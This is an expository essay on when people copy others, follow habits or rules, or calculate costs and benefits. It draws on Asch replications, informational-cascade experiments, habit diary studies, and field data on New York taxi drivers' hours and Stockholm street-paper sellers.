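Asch's subjects lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, paying everyone 20 Swiss francs for taking part and about half of the subjects another franc for each correct answer. Each subject judged ten sets of lines with five people who worked for the experimenters and gave wrong answers on six of the sets. The analysis covers 202 people.

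In the six rounds where the majority was wrong, subjects gave wrong answers 33% of the time without the extra payment and 25% of the time with it. Money reduced conformity, but people still often gave up a franc to agree with a wrong majority. One franc is not much, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger sum would eliminate the effect.

The difficulty of the task mattered too. In the unpaid group, 10% of subjects followed the majority on one of the six sets of lines and 47% on another. When the right answer is harder to see, people have more reason to think that others may have seen it better.

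This may help explain why earlier experiments with payment disagreed. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 study by Robert Baron and colleagues, who asked 90 people to identify suspects and describe figures after hearing two others give the same wrong answer. The chance of a $20 prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. Someone who wants to be right has a reason to ignore other people if she can see the answer, and to listen to them if she can't. The groups were small, so the result is only suggestive. In a larger online experiment, 391 people saw the most popular answer to each trivia question, and they chose it more often when correct answers paid more.

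Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects political questions, where they couldn't pay for correct answers because there were none. When the rest of the group said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects said so too, compared with 29% who said so when the rest of the group disagreed. Across five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. The questions were general, and many students may never have thought about them. Subjects also answered aloud, so the experiment doesn't show how many had changed their minds.

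According to Franzen and Mader, a review of 44 close replications of Asch's experiment found an average error rate of 25%, and recent studies found 25% in Japan and 35% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The effect is not limited to American students in the 1950s. But in all of these experiments, people resisted the majority more often than they followed it.

### When following others is the calculating choice

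Someone who copies others against her own evidence may be reasoning correctly. Suppose there are two urns, one in which two-thirds of the balls are red and one in which two-thirds are blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn. Players take turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it is. Anyone who guesses correctly wins a prize.

The first two players both say "red". The third draws a blue ball. What should she guess?

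The first player had only his own ball to go on, so he must have drawn red. If the second player had drawn blue, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and we can assume he would have trusted his own ball. His guess of "red" therefore means he drew red as well. So the third player knows of two red balls and his own blue one.

The probability of drawing red, red and blue, in that order, is ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/27 from the red urn and ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅔ = 2/27 from the blue urn. The two urns were equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

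P(red urn) = (4/27) / (4/27 + 2/27) = 2/3.

The third player has a two-in-three chance of winning if she says "red" and a one-in-three chance if she goes by her own ball. A player who maximises expected utility and cares only about the prize should therefore ignore her own ball and copy the others. She should still do so if she thinks the second player would have tossed a coin when the evidence was balanced, although her chance of winning then falls to five in nine.

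The fourth player knows that the third would have said "red" whichever ball she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess. He is in the same position as she was, and he should also say "red" whatever he draws. Everyone after the second player copies the earlier guesses, even if nobody cares about fitting in. Economists call this an informational cascade.

### Do people follow others when they should?

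The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this theory in a 1997 experiment. The experiment rewarded people for being right and not for agreeing with anyone, so Hung and Plott, in *Information Cascades*, call its rules "individualistic". Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed and thought their data fitted the theory well.

However, people can take part in a cascade without doing the calculation. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people combine the evidence as Bayes' rule requires and found little sign that they do. A much simpler rule, "follow your own signal", explained their subjects' guesses better. In the urn example, this means trusting one's own ball. The two rules often lead to the same guess, because a player's own ball often agrees with the guesses before it.

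A player's choice is revealing when her own signal disagrees with the others' guesses. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments to examine such cases. He used the data to estimate how often a player in each situation would have been right to go against her own signal, rather than assuming that the earlier players had reasoned perfectly. This matters because distrusting other people's guesses is sensible if they often make mistakes.

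Most players failed to follow others when that was the best choice. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than two to one, although any odds above even should have been enough. The third player in the urn example faces odds of exactly two to one, so she would be on the borderline, even though copying would double her chance of winning. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that players earned 53% of the possible payoffs in these situations, only slightly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

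These figures probably exaggerate the mistake. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker estimated from the data how reliable the signals were, although the players had been told the true figure. If, by chance, the private signals in a small experiment are wrong more often than usual, Weizsäcker's method may treat going against them as the best choice and count players as mistaken for trusting signals they had good reason to trust. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the method to simulated players who understood the game correctly, those players appeared to follow others too seldom.

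They repeated the analysis with the true reliability of the signals, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The two analyses share about 95% of their data, so the differences come mainly from the method:

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice made when it was to follow others | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of being wrong at which half of players abandon their own signal | 68% | 61% |

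On the corrected figures, people still followed others too rarely. They did so 60% of the time when it was the best choice, whereas they trusted their own signal 92% of the time when that was best. But the mistakes were not very expensive. When players should have followed others, they earned 87% of what they could have, and when they should have trusted their own signal, they earned 93%.

The bias may also depend on the experiment. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that it nearly disappeared in another of their studies, which had almost 20,000 observations. They recommend letting participants face many different situations, so practice may have reduced the bias, but the comparison does not establish this.

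People also differ in what information they seek. In *Information Choice in a Social Learning Experiment*, Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) made subjects choose between seeing a private signal and seeing earlier players' guesses. Subjects made this choice at different points in the sequence, and the first few players had few guesses to learn from. Some people chose sensibly and others were biased, so it would be misleading to describe everyone as either a copier or a loner.

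Research on advice has found something similar to the urn experiments. When people make an estimate and then see someone else's, they usually move less than halfway towards it, even if the other person is just as likely to be right. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Suppose two people guess the weight of a parcel, each with a typical error of 10 grams, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two guesses has a typical error of about 7.1 grams. If one of them instead combines 80% of her own guess with 20% of the other person's, her typical error is about 8.2 grams, so she gains from the advice but wastes much of its value.

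On the whole, people in these tasks don't follow others too readily, even when following would benefit them, and they can be too reluctant to learn from others. This suggests that people aren't conformists by default. But the urn experiments create little social pressure, so they don't contradict Asch's finding that some people will repeat an obvious mistake to avoid being the only dissenter.

### Counting the same evidence twice

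People sometimes copy too much because they misunderstand where other people's opinions came from. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker gave each participant a private number and asked them to estimate the sum of that number and the numbers given to everyone earlier in the line. Each participant could see all the earlier estimates.

The correct method is to add one's own number to the previous person's answer. If the first three people have the numbers 3, 5 and 2, they should answer 3, 8 and 10. But the third person might add both earlier answers to her own number and say 13. This counts the first person's 3 twice, because the second person's 8 already includes it.

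Three-quarters of participants used the correct method. The rest did not properly account for this repetition, which led to too much imitation and somewhat worse results overall. This happened without anyone needing to fear disagreement. The same error is easy to make outside a laboratory. For example, five friends who recommend a doctor may all have heard about her from the same person.

### Children who copy needless steps

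The third player in the urn example can explain why she copies, but much of what people learn from others comes without an explanation. Suppose an adult shows a child how to get a toy out of a box by tapping the lid twice with a stick and then sliding a bolt. Young children will often tap the lid too, even when the tapping plainly has nothing to do with the bolt. Psychologists call this over-imitation.

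One explanation is that the children think the tapping helps. They know that adults usually do things for a reason, and they can't always see how an unfamiliar object works, so copying everything may be a sensible choice. If the toy gives the child 10 units of utility and the time and effort of tapping take away 0.1, tapping is worthwhile as long as she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the box won't open without it.

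Another explanation is that the children think tapping is the proper way to open the box, just as there is a proper way to lay a table. If so, they are learning a norm or convention. Or they may want to please the adult.

These explanations make different predictions. A child who believes that the tapping works should do it even when she is alone, and should stop once she has seen the box open without it. A child who thinks it is the proper way may continue after learning that it is unnecessary, and may object when someone else leaves it out. A child who wants to please the adult should stop when the adult leaves. Because children's copying of the tapping is compatible with all three explanations, it can't show that people are built to follow custom regardless of results. The same child's motive may also differ between a strange machine and a game with obvious rules.

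### Cassava and the case for trusting tradition

Scholars of cultural evolution argue that it can be wise to copy steps without understanding them, and they often cite cassava as an example. The root is a staple food in much of the tropics, but bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Traditional preparation can include peeling, grating, soaking, fermenting and drying, and may take several days. Together, these steps can remove most of the poison.

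Small amounts of cyanide can do damage slowly, so a cook who tests whether all this work is necessary can be misled. If she leaves out a day of soaking, the food tastes fine and nobody in the family falls ill that week, she would naturally conclude that the soaking was a waste of time. If someone became ill months later, she might never connect the illness with the change. A cook who did what her mother did, without asking why, would have protected her family better.

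The chemistry is sound, and the argument shows that careful individual judgement can fail when harm is slow and hard to trace. But it does not show that cooks follow the method blindly. Bitter cassava tastes bitter, and a badly prepared meal can make people ill within hours, so people could have discovered many of the steps by trial and error and could still know roughly what they are for. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to identify steps that prevent only slow, invisible harm, then find out what cooks believe about those steps and what they do when a shortcut becomes available.

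Some steps may have other benefits that are easy to notice. Drying makes the food keep longer, and grating makes it easier to turn into flour. If people adopted a step for one of these reasons, its effect on cyanide would be accidental, and the example would be weak evidence of trust in tradition.

The cassava example is also subject to selection bias, since it is well known because the method works. A community that copied an inadequate method just as faithfully would have had bad results and would be less likely to appear in a discussion of the wisdom of tradition. To know whether copying one's elders generally helps, we would need to count the failures as well.

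A cook who doesn't know why soaking cassava matters may still have good reason to do it. She can see that people who prepare cassava in the usual way are mostly healthy, which is evidence for the method as a whole. If that is why she copies it, she is reasoning about consequences, and a trusted nurse who recommended a quicker method might persuade her to change. The nurse may have less success if the cook copies it because that is how a respectable woman in her village cooks.

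### When copying preserves mistakes

Both the benefit and the danger of copying can be measured in the urn example. A player who relies only on her own ball is right two times in three. If the first two players agree, they are right four times in five, so a later player who copies them improves her chances. But in the remaining one case in five, both have drawn misleading balls, and everyone after them copies the mistake.

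A hundred people who all say "red" provide no more evidence than the first two, because the other 98 would have said it regardless of their own evidence. If 101 people each wrote down a guess before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Copying wastes nearly all of this information, even though each person who copies makes the best choice for herself.

People who trust their own signals too much may therefore help others. If the third player draws a blue ball and says "blue", she probably loses her prize, but she gives the fourth player information he would not have had if she had copied. So the stubbornness that Weizsäcker found may cost individuals money but help a group recover from a bad start.

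Copying is most likely to beat individual calculation when the people being copied have formed their opinions separately, when they have seen results that the copier can't easily observe, and when experimenting is dangerous. It is also more likely to help if bad methods fail visibly, so that people abandon them before others copy them. It is most likely to preserve a mistake when everyone has learned from the same source, or when people keep their doubts to themselves. Slow and hidden harm makes individual experiments unreliable and also prevents a community from noticing that its tradition is harmful. A bad custom can therefore last for a very long time without anyone wanting to keep it for its own sake.

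## When people calculate and when they follow a role, rule or habit

The cook who soaks her cassava makes the same meal whether she is thinking about poison, her neighbours or nothing in particular, so psychologists can't tell from the meal how she decided. Instead, they ask people about their decisions, interrupt them during the day, track what they look at, or hurry them and see what changes.

### Head, heart and book

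Weber and Lindemann, in *From intuition to analysis*, distinguish decisions that people make with the head, with the heart and "by the book". Engel and Weber (2007), in *The impact of institutions on the decision how to decide*, call these modes calculation, affect and recognition, and divide recognition into three kinds:

| Mode | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Evaluates the options and compares them | Comparing cars on price, safety and running costs |
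| Feeling | Goes by an immediate reaction | Hiring the candidate one likes |
| Recognition of a case | Recalls what worked in similar situations | An experienced firefighter entering a burning house |
| Recognition of a rule | Applies a rule for this kind of situation | A recovering alcoholic refusing a drink |
| Recognition of a role | Does what someone in this position should do | A doctor stopping at a road accident, though late for a meeting |

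Only some of the recognition modes fit the social account. The doctor's duty depends on what others expect of doctors, but the firefighter relies on experience, and the alcoholic may have made the rule for himself. Recognition can also begin as calculation. Weber and Lindemann argue that some expert intuition is analysis that has become automatic with practice, so a chess grandmaster may no longer be aware of the reasoning behind a move.

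According to Engel and Weber, people have several modes of deciding because they have several needs. Calculation is best for getting material results, following a role gives people a sense of belonging, and following a feeling lets them assert their independence. People's own reports fit this idea fairly well. *How we decide shapes what we choose* (Reeck, Gamma and Weber, 2022) summarises Weber and Lindemann's findings that people tend to calculate when they choose an investment, go by feeling when they choose a dish in a restaurant, and consult their role when a decision concerns religion or politics. They can also use more than one mode at once.

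The boundaries between the modes are not always clear. *Assessing how we decide* presents a 24-item questionnaire that separates six modes: calculation, feeling, habit, social norms, identity and morality. It groups the last four as rule-based. But its moral mode involves considering what does the most good, which means comparing outcomes, so the questionnaire may count some reasoning about consequences as rule-following.

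People may also be wrong about how they decided. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping among 809 adults online and coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but people tended to overlook habit when explaining their behaviour. Surveys of decision modes may therefore underestimate how often people act out of habit.

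### Decisions in novels

Novelists can describe a character's thoughts directly, so *How Do I Choose Thee?* (Weber, Ames and Blais, 2004) uses novels to study decisions. It covers 372 major decisions in 16 American and 13 Chinese twentieth-century novels, including *The Great Gatsby* and *Rickshaw Boy*. Two readers picked out the decisions, and two others recorded how the characters made them.

Characters explicitly weighed outcomes in 36% of the decisions and recognised a relevant case, rule or role in 40%. Negative feelings such as guilt or anger played a part in 46%, and positive feelings in 21%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some characters used several modes. The share for calculation is low given that Weber and colleagues left out daily routines and included only episodes in which the character gave some thought to possible outcomes.

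Characters were more likely to calculate about money and careers (a correlation of 0.23) and less likely to calculate when they were in conflict with someone (−0.16). They were more likely to use recognition when they felt a sense of obligation (0.15) or were under time pressure (0.11). These correlations are weak. Time pressure, for example, accounts for only about 1% of the variation in whether characters used recognition.

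Chinese characters relied on roles more often than American characters did. They also calculated less often, after Weber and colleagues controlled for other differences between the decisions. But characters from both countries used each mode for much the same kinds of decision.

All this is evidence about what novelists and their readers find believable. Weber and colleagues defend the method by citing earlier research that checked 36 established findings about conflict against fiction from four countries. On average, 87% of the findings held in uncensored novels. Still, fiction may exaggerate guilt and anger and leave out much of the calculation people do, because a good scene needs a character with strong feelings and few readers would enjoy long passages of arithmetic.

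### Whether the mode changes the choice

Reeck and colleagues tested whether people's choices differ with the mode they use to decide, in six studies of household electricity plans. The greener plan typically cost more or restricted when people could use their appliances. People were most likely to calculate, and those who calculated more chose greener plans less often. Greener choices were more common among people who relied more on feeling or on a role.

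People who already cared about the climate might have been less inclined to calculate, so Reeck and colleagues also encouraged some participants to think in terms of a role instead of costs and benefits. This made them more likely to choose the greener plan, and how much they used the role mode helped explain the change.

A customer who calculates might still reject the cheaper plan, because she can weigh the climate as well as her bill. The result suggests that when people calculate, they leave out some of what they care about, perhaps because prices are easier to compare than small contributions to cleaner air. Alternatively, mentioning a role may have reminded people of the environment or hinted at the answer the researchers would approve of.

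### How much of the day is habit

People do many things without making what they would call a decision. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students at Texas A&M University a watch that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking when it chimed. In one study, 70 students reported a single activity each hour for a day. In another, 209 reported everything they were doing each hour for two days.

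Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it nearly every day and usually in the same place. By this definition, habits made up 35% of activities in the smaller study and 43% in the larger one. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, report about 45% for students and members of the wider community.

Repetition alone doesn't show that people act without thinking. Someone might eat at the same café every day because she checks the menu each morning and finds it the best value. But the students' thoughts suggest that repeated activities did need less attention:

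| | Thinking about the activity | Thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Habits, smaller study | 40% | 60% |
| Other activities, smaller study | 70% | 29% |
| Habits, larger study | 44% | 51% |
| Other activities, larger study | 60% | 36% |

(Wood and colleagues could not classify some entries.)

Students in the larger study also said that they thought less before starting habitual activities and that these activities needed less attention. However, mind-wandering does not prove that an activity is habitual, and students still thought about their habits more than 40% of the time. Some of these thoughts were about general aims, such as eating more healthily, and did not guide each step of the action.

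Habits also differ from considered choices in what predicts them. Wood and colleagues cite research in which people's stated intentions best predicted what they did in new or changing situations, while their past behaviour best predicted what they did repeatedly in a stable setting. The psychologist Icek Ajzen objected that past behaviour may seem important only because people's intentions are vague or unrealistic when researchers ask about them. Wood and colleagues reply that poor measurement alone would not explain why past behaviour predicts best specifically where habits are likely to form.

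### Starting by habit and carrying on by habit

Habit can govern how a person starts an action or how she performs it, but only a habitual start replaces the decision about what to do. A commuter may think hard about whether to drive or take the train, then drive without thinking about the gears. Or she may get into the car automatically, then have to concentrate because of roadworks.

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, measured habit and intention separately. Six times a day for a week, they asked 105 people in Britain and Australia what they were doing, to what extent they had started it and were doing it out of habit, and whether they intended to do it. People started 65% of the activities out of habit, and habit helped them perform 88%. 76% of the activities were in line with their intentions.

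The Texas estimate depended on how often and where students did something, whereas Rebar and colleagues asked people directly about habit, so the 65% does not mean that people have become more habitual since 2002.

CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025), a summary from the university of some of the researchers, reports a 46% overlap between habits and intentions. If this is the share of all activities that were both intended and started by habit, subtraction gives the rest:

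| | In line with intention | Not in line with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 19% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% |

On these figures, people intended to do about 71% of the activities they started by habit, compared with about 86% of the others. Habits usually matched intentions, as we would expect if many habits began as deliberate choices. Someone who once compared breakfasts and settled on oats doesn't need to repeat the comparison every morning, and her choices could still fit a utility function.

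Most habits are also not social patterns, since most people would keep brushing their teeth if they learned their neighbours had stopped. So the large share of habitual behaviour is evidence that people don't calculate constantly, but it doesn't support the view that they mainly follow custom.

Psychologists disagree about whether habits serve goals. A person who keeps eating stale popcorn at the cinema may want the familiar experience of eating popcorn there. But Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) warn that if we can always suggest another goal, no behaviour could refute the claim that goals drive behaviour. Likewise, no behaviour could refute the claim that people maximise utility if utility can include anything.

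### Planning or repeating what paid off

Researchers use a two-step game to separate people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded. Suppose a player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet otherwise, and ship B does the reverse. On the planet she reaches, she picks an alien, who may give her a coin. Each alien's chance of giving a coin changes slowly, so she has to keep learning.

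The revealing moment comes after an unusual flight. Say she takes ship A, happens to land on the blue planet, and wins a coin. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take ship A again. A player who plans will think that the blue planet now looks promising and that ship B is more likely to take her there. If she puts the chance of a coin at 0.7 on the blue planet and 0.4 on the red one, her chances of winning are:

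Ship A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

Ship B: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

So she should switch to B, even though A has just led to a win. After an ordinary flight and a win, both kinds of player would stay with the same ship, so researchers need the unusual flights to tell them apart.

A player who sometimes switches and sometimes stays after these wins may be combining planning with repetition, or she may only be planning, with a mistaken idea of how the game works. If she believes that some ships are lucky and that luck travels with the passenger, going back to ship A is a sensible plan. An analysis that assumes everyone understood the rules would count her choice as repeating a rewarded act. Clearer instructions should remove this apparent repetition, but should make little difference to someone who repeats choices without planning.

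Even a player who only repeats rewarded choices is responding to results, and she would soon abandon a spaceship that stopped bringing rewards. She differs from a planner in how she uses those results. There is also no custom about which spaceship to take, so we can't learn much about custom from the game.

### Looking for weighting and adding

If people judge gambles by multiplying and adding, what they look at should show signs of it. Suppose one gamble gives a 60% chance of 50 and a 40% chance of 10, and another gives a 30% chance of 90 and a 70% chance of 5. For someone whose utility equals the amount of money, the first is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 and the second is worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5 = 30.5.

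To work this out, she needs all four prizes and their chances, and her eyes should move between each prize and its chance. Another person might just choose the gamble whose lowest prize is higher. He would compare 10 with 5 and could ignore the chances. Both would take the first gamble, but researchers could tell them apart by tracking their eye movements.

Ignoring the chances is good evidence that someone is not calculating expected utility. Looking at every number is weaker evidence that they are calculating it, because people may read the whole screen before applying a simple rule. It is also hard to tell expected utility from prospect theory using eye movements, because both involve adding up weighted outcomes, though with different weights.

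Response times are just as ambiguous. A quick answer may not rule out calculation, even though multiplying each prize by its chance should take longer when there are more prizes. In a doctoral dissertation on intuitive and deliberate decisions, Horstmann describes a proposal by the psychologists Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch that people can weight and add information automatically. If they are right, a person could combine the prizes and chances quickly without being aware of it, much as a cricketer judges where a ball will land without solving equations.

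### Deciding in a hurry

According to one theory of cooperation, people cooperate on impulse and have to think before acting selfishly. In daily life we mostly deal with people we will meet again, so cooperating usually benefits us and becomes a habit. We notice only on reflection that a stranger in an experiment can't return the favour.

In a common test, four players each have $10 and decide how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in $10, everyone ends up with $20. But each dollar that a player contributes returns only 50 cents to her, so she earns most by contributing nothing. The experimenter makes some players decide within a few seconds and others wait before answering. If the theory is right, the hurried players should contribute more.

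The result can be misleading if the analysis leaves out players who miss the deadline. Suppose each group has 100 players, half of whom would give everything and half nothing, however long they had. Suppose also that generous players are naturally faster, so that 40 of the 50 generous players but only 20 of the 50 selfish ones meet the deadline. Without the late answers, the analysis would count 60 hurried players, of whom 40 (67%) would be generous, compared with 50% of those who waited. The time limit would seem to have made people more generous even though it had not changed anyone's decision.

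Researchers can avoid this by counting every player, late or not, and by publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data. Mistakes would still be a problem, because a player who means to give nothing can only err by giving too much. If hurried players make more mistakes, the selfish ones will look more generous. A good test therefore also needs a game in which the selfish choice is in the middle of the range.

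### Refusing to trade

Some people say no amount of money would persuade them to let a company cut down an ancient forest. Psychologists call a value that someone refuses to trade in this way a protected value. Such a value seems to conflict with the continuity axiom, which implies that a large enough gain would justify some small risk to the forest.

We could represent the refusal by giving the forest a very high utility. Say that losing it has a utility of −1,000,000, and that driving to work adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a fire that destroys it. The expected loss from the drive is 0.001, so she can drive without much concern. But if the utility is finite, some sum of money would be enough to buy the forest. If we make the loss infinitely bad, no sum is enough, but then she can't drive to work either. Someone who refuses to sell at any price and still drives seems to be following a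 rule against selling, rather than giving the forest an enormous weight.

We could test this by asking whether she would sell one forest if that were the only way to save two others like it. She should agree if she only wants as much forest as possible to survive, but she may refuse if she thinks it wrong to sell a forest, even though more trees would be lost.

An offer of money might even make such a person more determined. Suppose villagers are asked to give up a field containing their ancestors' graves as part of a peace agreement. If they cared only about peace, land and money, adding a payment should make the agreement more attractive. But a payment can also turn a sacrifice for peace into a sale of the graves, and some villagers who would have given up the field for peace may refuse to sell it. In the lost-wallet experiment, larger sums also made people less willing to keep the money.

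The explanation could also be purely consequentialist, since the villagers may take a generous offer as a sign that the field is worth more than they thought, or that the other side expects trouble. To distinguish the explanations, an experimenter could offer the same value in another form, such as an apology or a new cemetery. People who object to selling might accept that offer, but those who suspect a bad bargain should remain suspicious.

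People's statements about protected values are weak evidence by themselves, because people can tell a researcher that no price would be high enough without having to turn down any money. In the novels, ethical decisions were correlated with recognising a case, rule or role, but only weakly (0.14). Weber and colleagues suggest that people want to be able to justify ethical decisions to themselves and others, and a rule makes this easier.

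### Which conditions favour calculation

People may follow rules for the same reason when they have to answer to someone else. Engel and Weber argue that an employee who must justify a decision to a supervisor would do well to follow a rule. A loan officer who turns down an applicant can defend the decision more easily by citing the bank's written limit than by citing her own estimate of the risk. But a supervisor who asks to see the expected costs and benefits might encourage calculation, so the effect should depend on what the supervisor accepts as a good justification.

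High stakes don't always lead to calculation either. In the novels, characters took longer over important decisions and used more modes. People deciding whether to emigrate may want to weigh the results but have no idea what their new life would be like. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes simpler strategies for such cases, including learning from people who have already made the choice, trying it out in small reversible steps, and securing a home abroad before leaving. People can use these strategies to take account of results without assigning a utility to each one.

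Feedback can lead people to calculate less while bringing their choices closer to expected utility theory. Firefighters and pilots learn from repeated experience to recognise what a situation requires, so they have less need to compare options. Experience may also make choices more consistent, as the professional traders' answers to the Allais problem suggest. An expert who recognises what to do may therefore fit the theory better than a novice who calculates.

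| Condition | Direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Towards longer thought and a mixture of modes, not clearly towards calculation | Weak: small correlations in novels |
| Novelty | Towards thinking about the action and away from habit | Moderate: two diary studies of students, without random assignment |
| Repeated feedback | Towards recognition, possibly with more consistent choices | Moderate for recognition among experts; weak for consistency, which rests on comparing traders with students |
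| Explicit numbers | Towards calculation | Moderate: fewer people waited at the red light after working out the cost, but this shows a change in behaviour rather than in how they decided |
| Accountability | Towards rules that others accept, unless they expect a calculation | Weak: mainly a theoretical argument |
| Salience of a role | Towards doing what suits the role | Moderate: an experiment changed people's choices, but only between electricity plans |

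## Field data on incentives, defaults and social pressure

An experienced taxi driver has had far more practice at one kind of decision than a student in a laboratory, and his mistakes cost him money. In New York, a driver typically leases a cab for a 12-hour shift, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, and keeps all the fares and tips. He can stop whenever he likes, so his hours are a good test of whether people weigh costs and benefits at work.

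### Taxi drivers and the daily target

Suppose a driver can make $30 an hour on Monday and $20 an hour on Tuesday. If he goes home each day once he has made $240, he works eight hours on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, earning $480. If he worked 12 hours on Monday and eight on Tuesday, he would earn $520 for the same 20 hours. Someone who weighs money against free time should therefore work longer on the day that pays more.

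The social account is less definite. Drivers would keep the same hours whatever the pay if they share an idea of a proper day's work, but would behave like the man with the $240 target if they share an idea of proper takings. Economists distinguish these cases by the elasticity of hours, the percentage change in hours when hourly earnings rise by 1%. It is positive for a driver who works longer on good days, zero for one with fixed hours, and −1 for one with a fixed target.

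In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found negative wage elasticities in two of their three samples, meaning that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Among inexperienced drivers, the elasticities were about −1. They inferred that drivers set themselves a daily income target. Prospect theory could explain this behaviour, because a driver who treats the target as a reference point minds falling short of it more than he enjoys beating it. He would still be maximising a utility function, but one whose slope changes at the target.

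The three samples contained only 70, 1,044 and 712 shifts, and errors in recorded hours could bias the results. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours worked. If a driver makes $240 in eight hours but is recorded as working ten, he seems to have earned $24 an hour instead of $30, so the error makes the day look both longer and worse paid. Enough errors of this kind will produce a negative elasticity even if earnings don't affect when drivers stop. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day, but they had few other drivers to compare.

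Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, which a journal published in 2015, used electronic records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. His main sample covers 8,802 drivers and just over five million shifts. To avoid the division problem, he used the average earnings of a separate group of drivers to estimate how good each day was:

| Shifts | Elasticity from the driver's own earnings | Elasticity using other drivers' earnings |
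|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Day | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Night | −0.15 | 0.63 |

With the correction, a 10% rise in hourly earnings goes with about 6% more hours. The response is larger at night, probably because night drivers can decide when to stop based on how the evening is going, while day drivers have to hand over the cab at a fixed time. The correction isn't perfect, since conditions on a particular day can affect both earnings and drivers' willingness to work. On a religious festival, for example, many drivers may stay at home, leaving more passengers for the others.

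Farber also checked whether daily pay varied too much for income targets to affect drivers' hours. If a target reflects what a driver expects to earn, it should matter only when the day's pay is fairly close to normal, because drivers will stop short of it on very bad days and continue past it on very good ones. Assuming modest loss aversion, Farber calculated that the target should determine hours whenever pay was between about 14% below and 13% above what drivers expected, a range that covers about 98% of the days in his data. Even on the half of days when pay was closest to normal, the elasticity was 0.38.

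Farber also found that taxi drivers don't earn more per hour in the rain. This undercuts the target theory's explanation for why taxis are hard to find in wet weather, which was that more passengers let drivers reach their targets early. Cabs are occupied for 4.8% more of the time when it rains, but they cover 2.4% fewer miles with passengers, probably because traffic is slow. There are also 7.1% fewer cabs on the street, which could be because driving in the rain is unpleasant and doesn't pay any better.

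Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, note that in Farber's published results a third of day drivers and a seventh of night drivers had negative elasticities. Few were close to −1. In the 2014 version of Farber's paper, about one day driver in 800 had an elasticity below −0.5. New drivers' elasticity rose from about 0.3 in their second week to 0.7 in their third year. Those who quit within 12 shifts had responded less to pay from the start, but elasticity also rose among drivers who stayed, so drivers seem to have learned from experience.

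The drivers may have learned a set of rules. Only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings was unpredictable. Most of the rest depended on the hour and the day of the week, so a driver who followed his colleagues' advice never to waste a Friday night would have done well without calculating anything. But the estimates in the table already allow for the day of the week and the time of year. Custom could explain them only if drivers had a custom of staying out when business was unexpectedly good, and following that custom is close to maximising.

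### When the money came in

Targets may still have some influence. Thakral and Tô analysed about 5.8 million taxi shifts from 2013 to see whether the timing of a driver's earnings affected the decision to stop work. For a driver who has worked eight and a half hours, having earned 10% more that day raises the probability of stopping by 3%. If the extra money came in the last hour, it raises the probability by 10%, and if it came in the first four hours, it makes little or no difference.

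A fixed daily target can't explain this, because every dollar would count equally towards it. Simply weighing money against leisure can't explain it either, especially as a good hour usually means the next will be good too. Thakral and Tô propose that a driver's reference point moves during the day, adjusting to about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four. This would reconcile much of the earlier evidence, since drivers would look like maximisers over a whole day but overreact to recent luck. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* also supports income targets, using data on bookings in Singapore that fell through by chance.

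Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, varied people's pay at random instead. Sellers of a Stockholm street paper, most of them homeless or precariously housed, buy each copy for 40 kronor and sell it for 80. A coin toss decided whether each of 109 sellers got a bonus on the October or November issue. The bonus was 10 kronor per copy sold through a mobile payment system, which handles about 80% of sales. A seller aiming to make 400 kronor a day would need to sell ten copies without the bonus and only eight with it, so he would sell fewer. But the sellers with the October bonus sold more.

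This is good evidence against fixed targets among people many would not expect to maximise. It is a less reliable measure of how strongly they respond to pay, because the sellers waiting for the November bonus may have saved their energy for it, and the extra money may have helped others buy more copies to sell.

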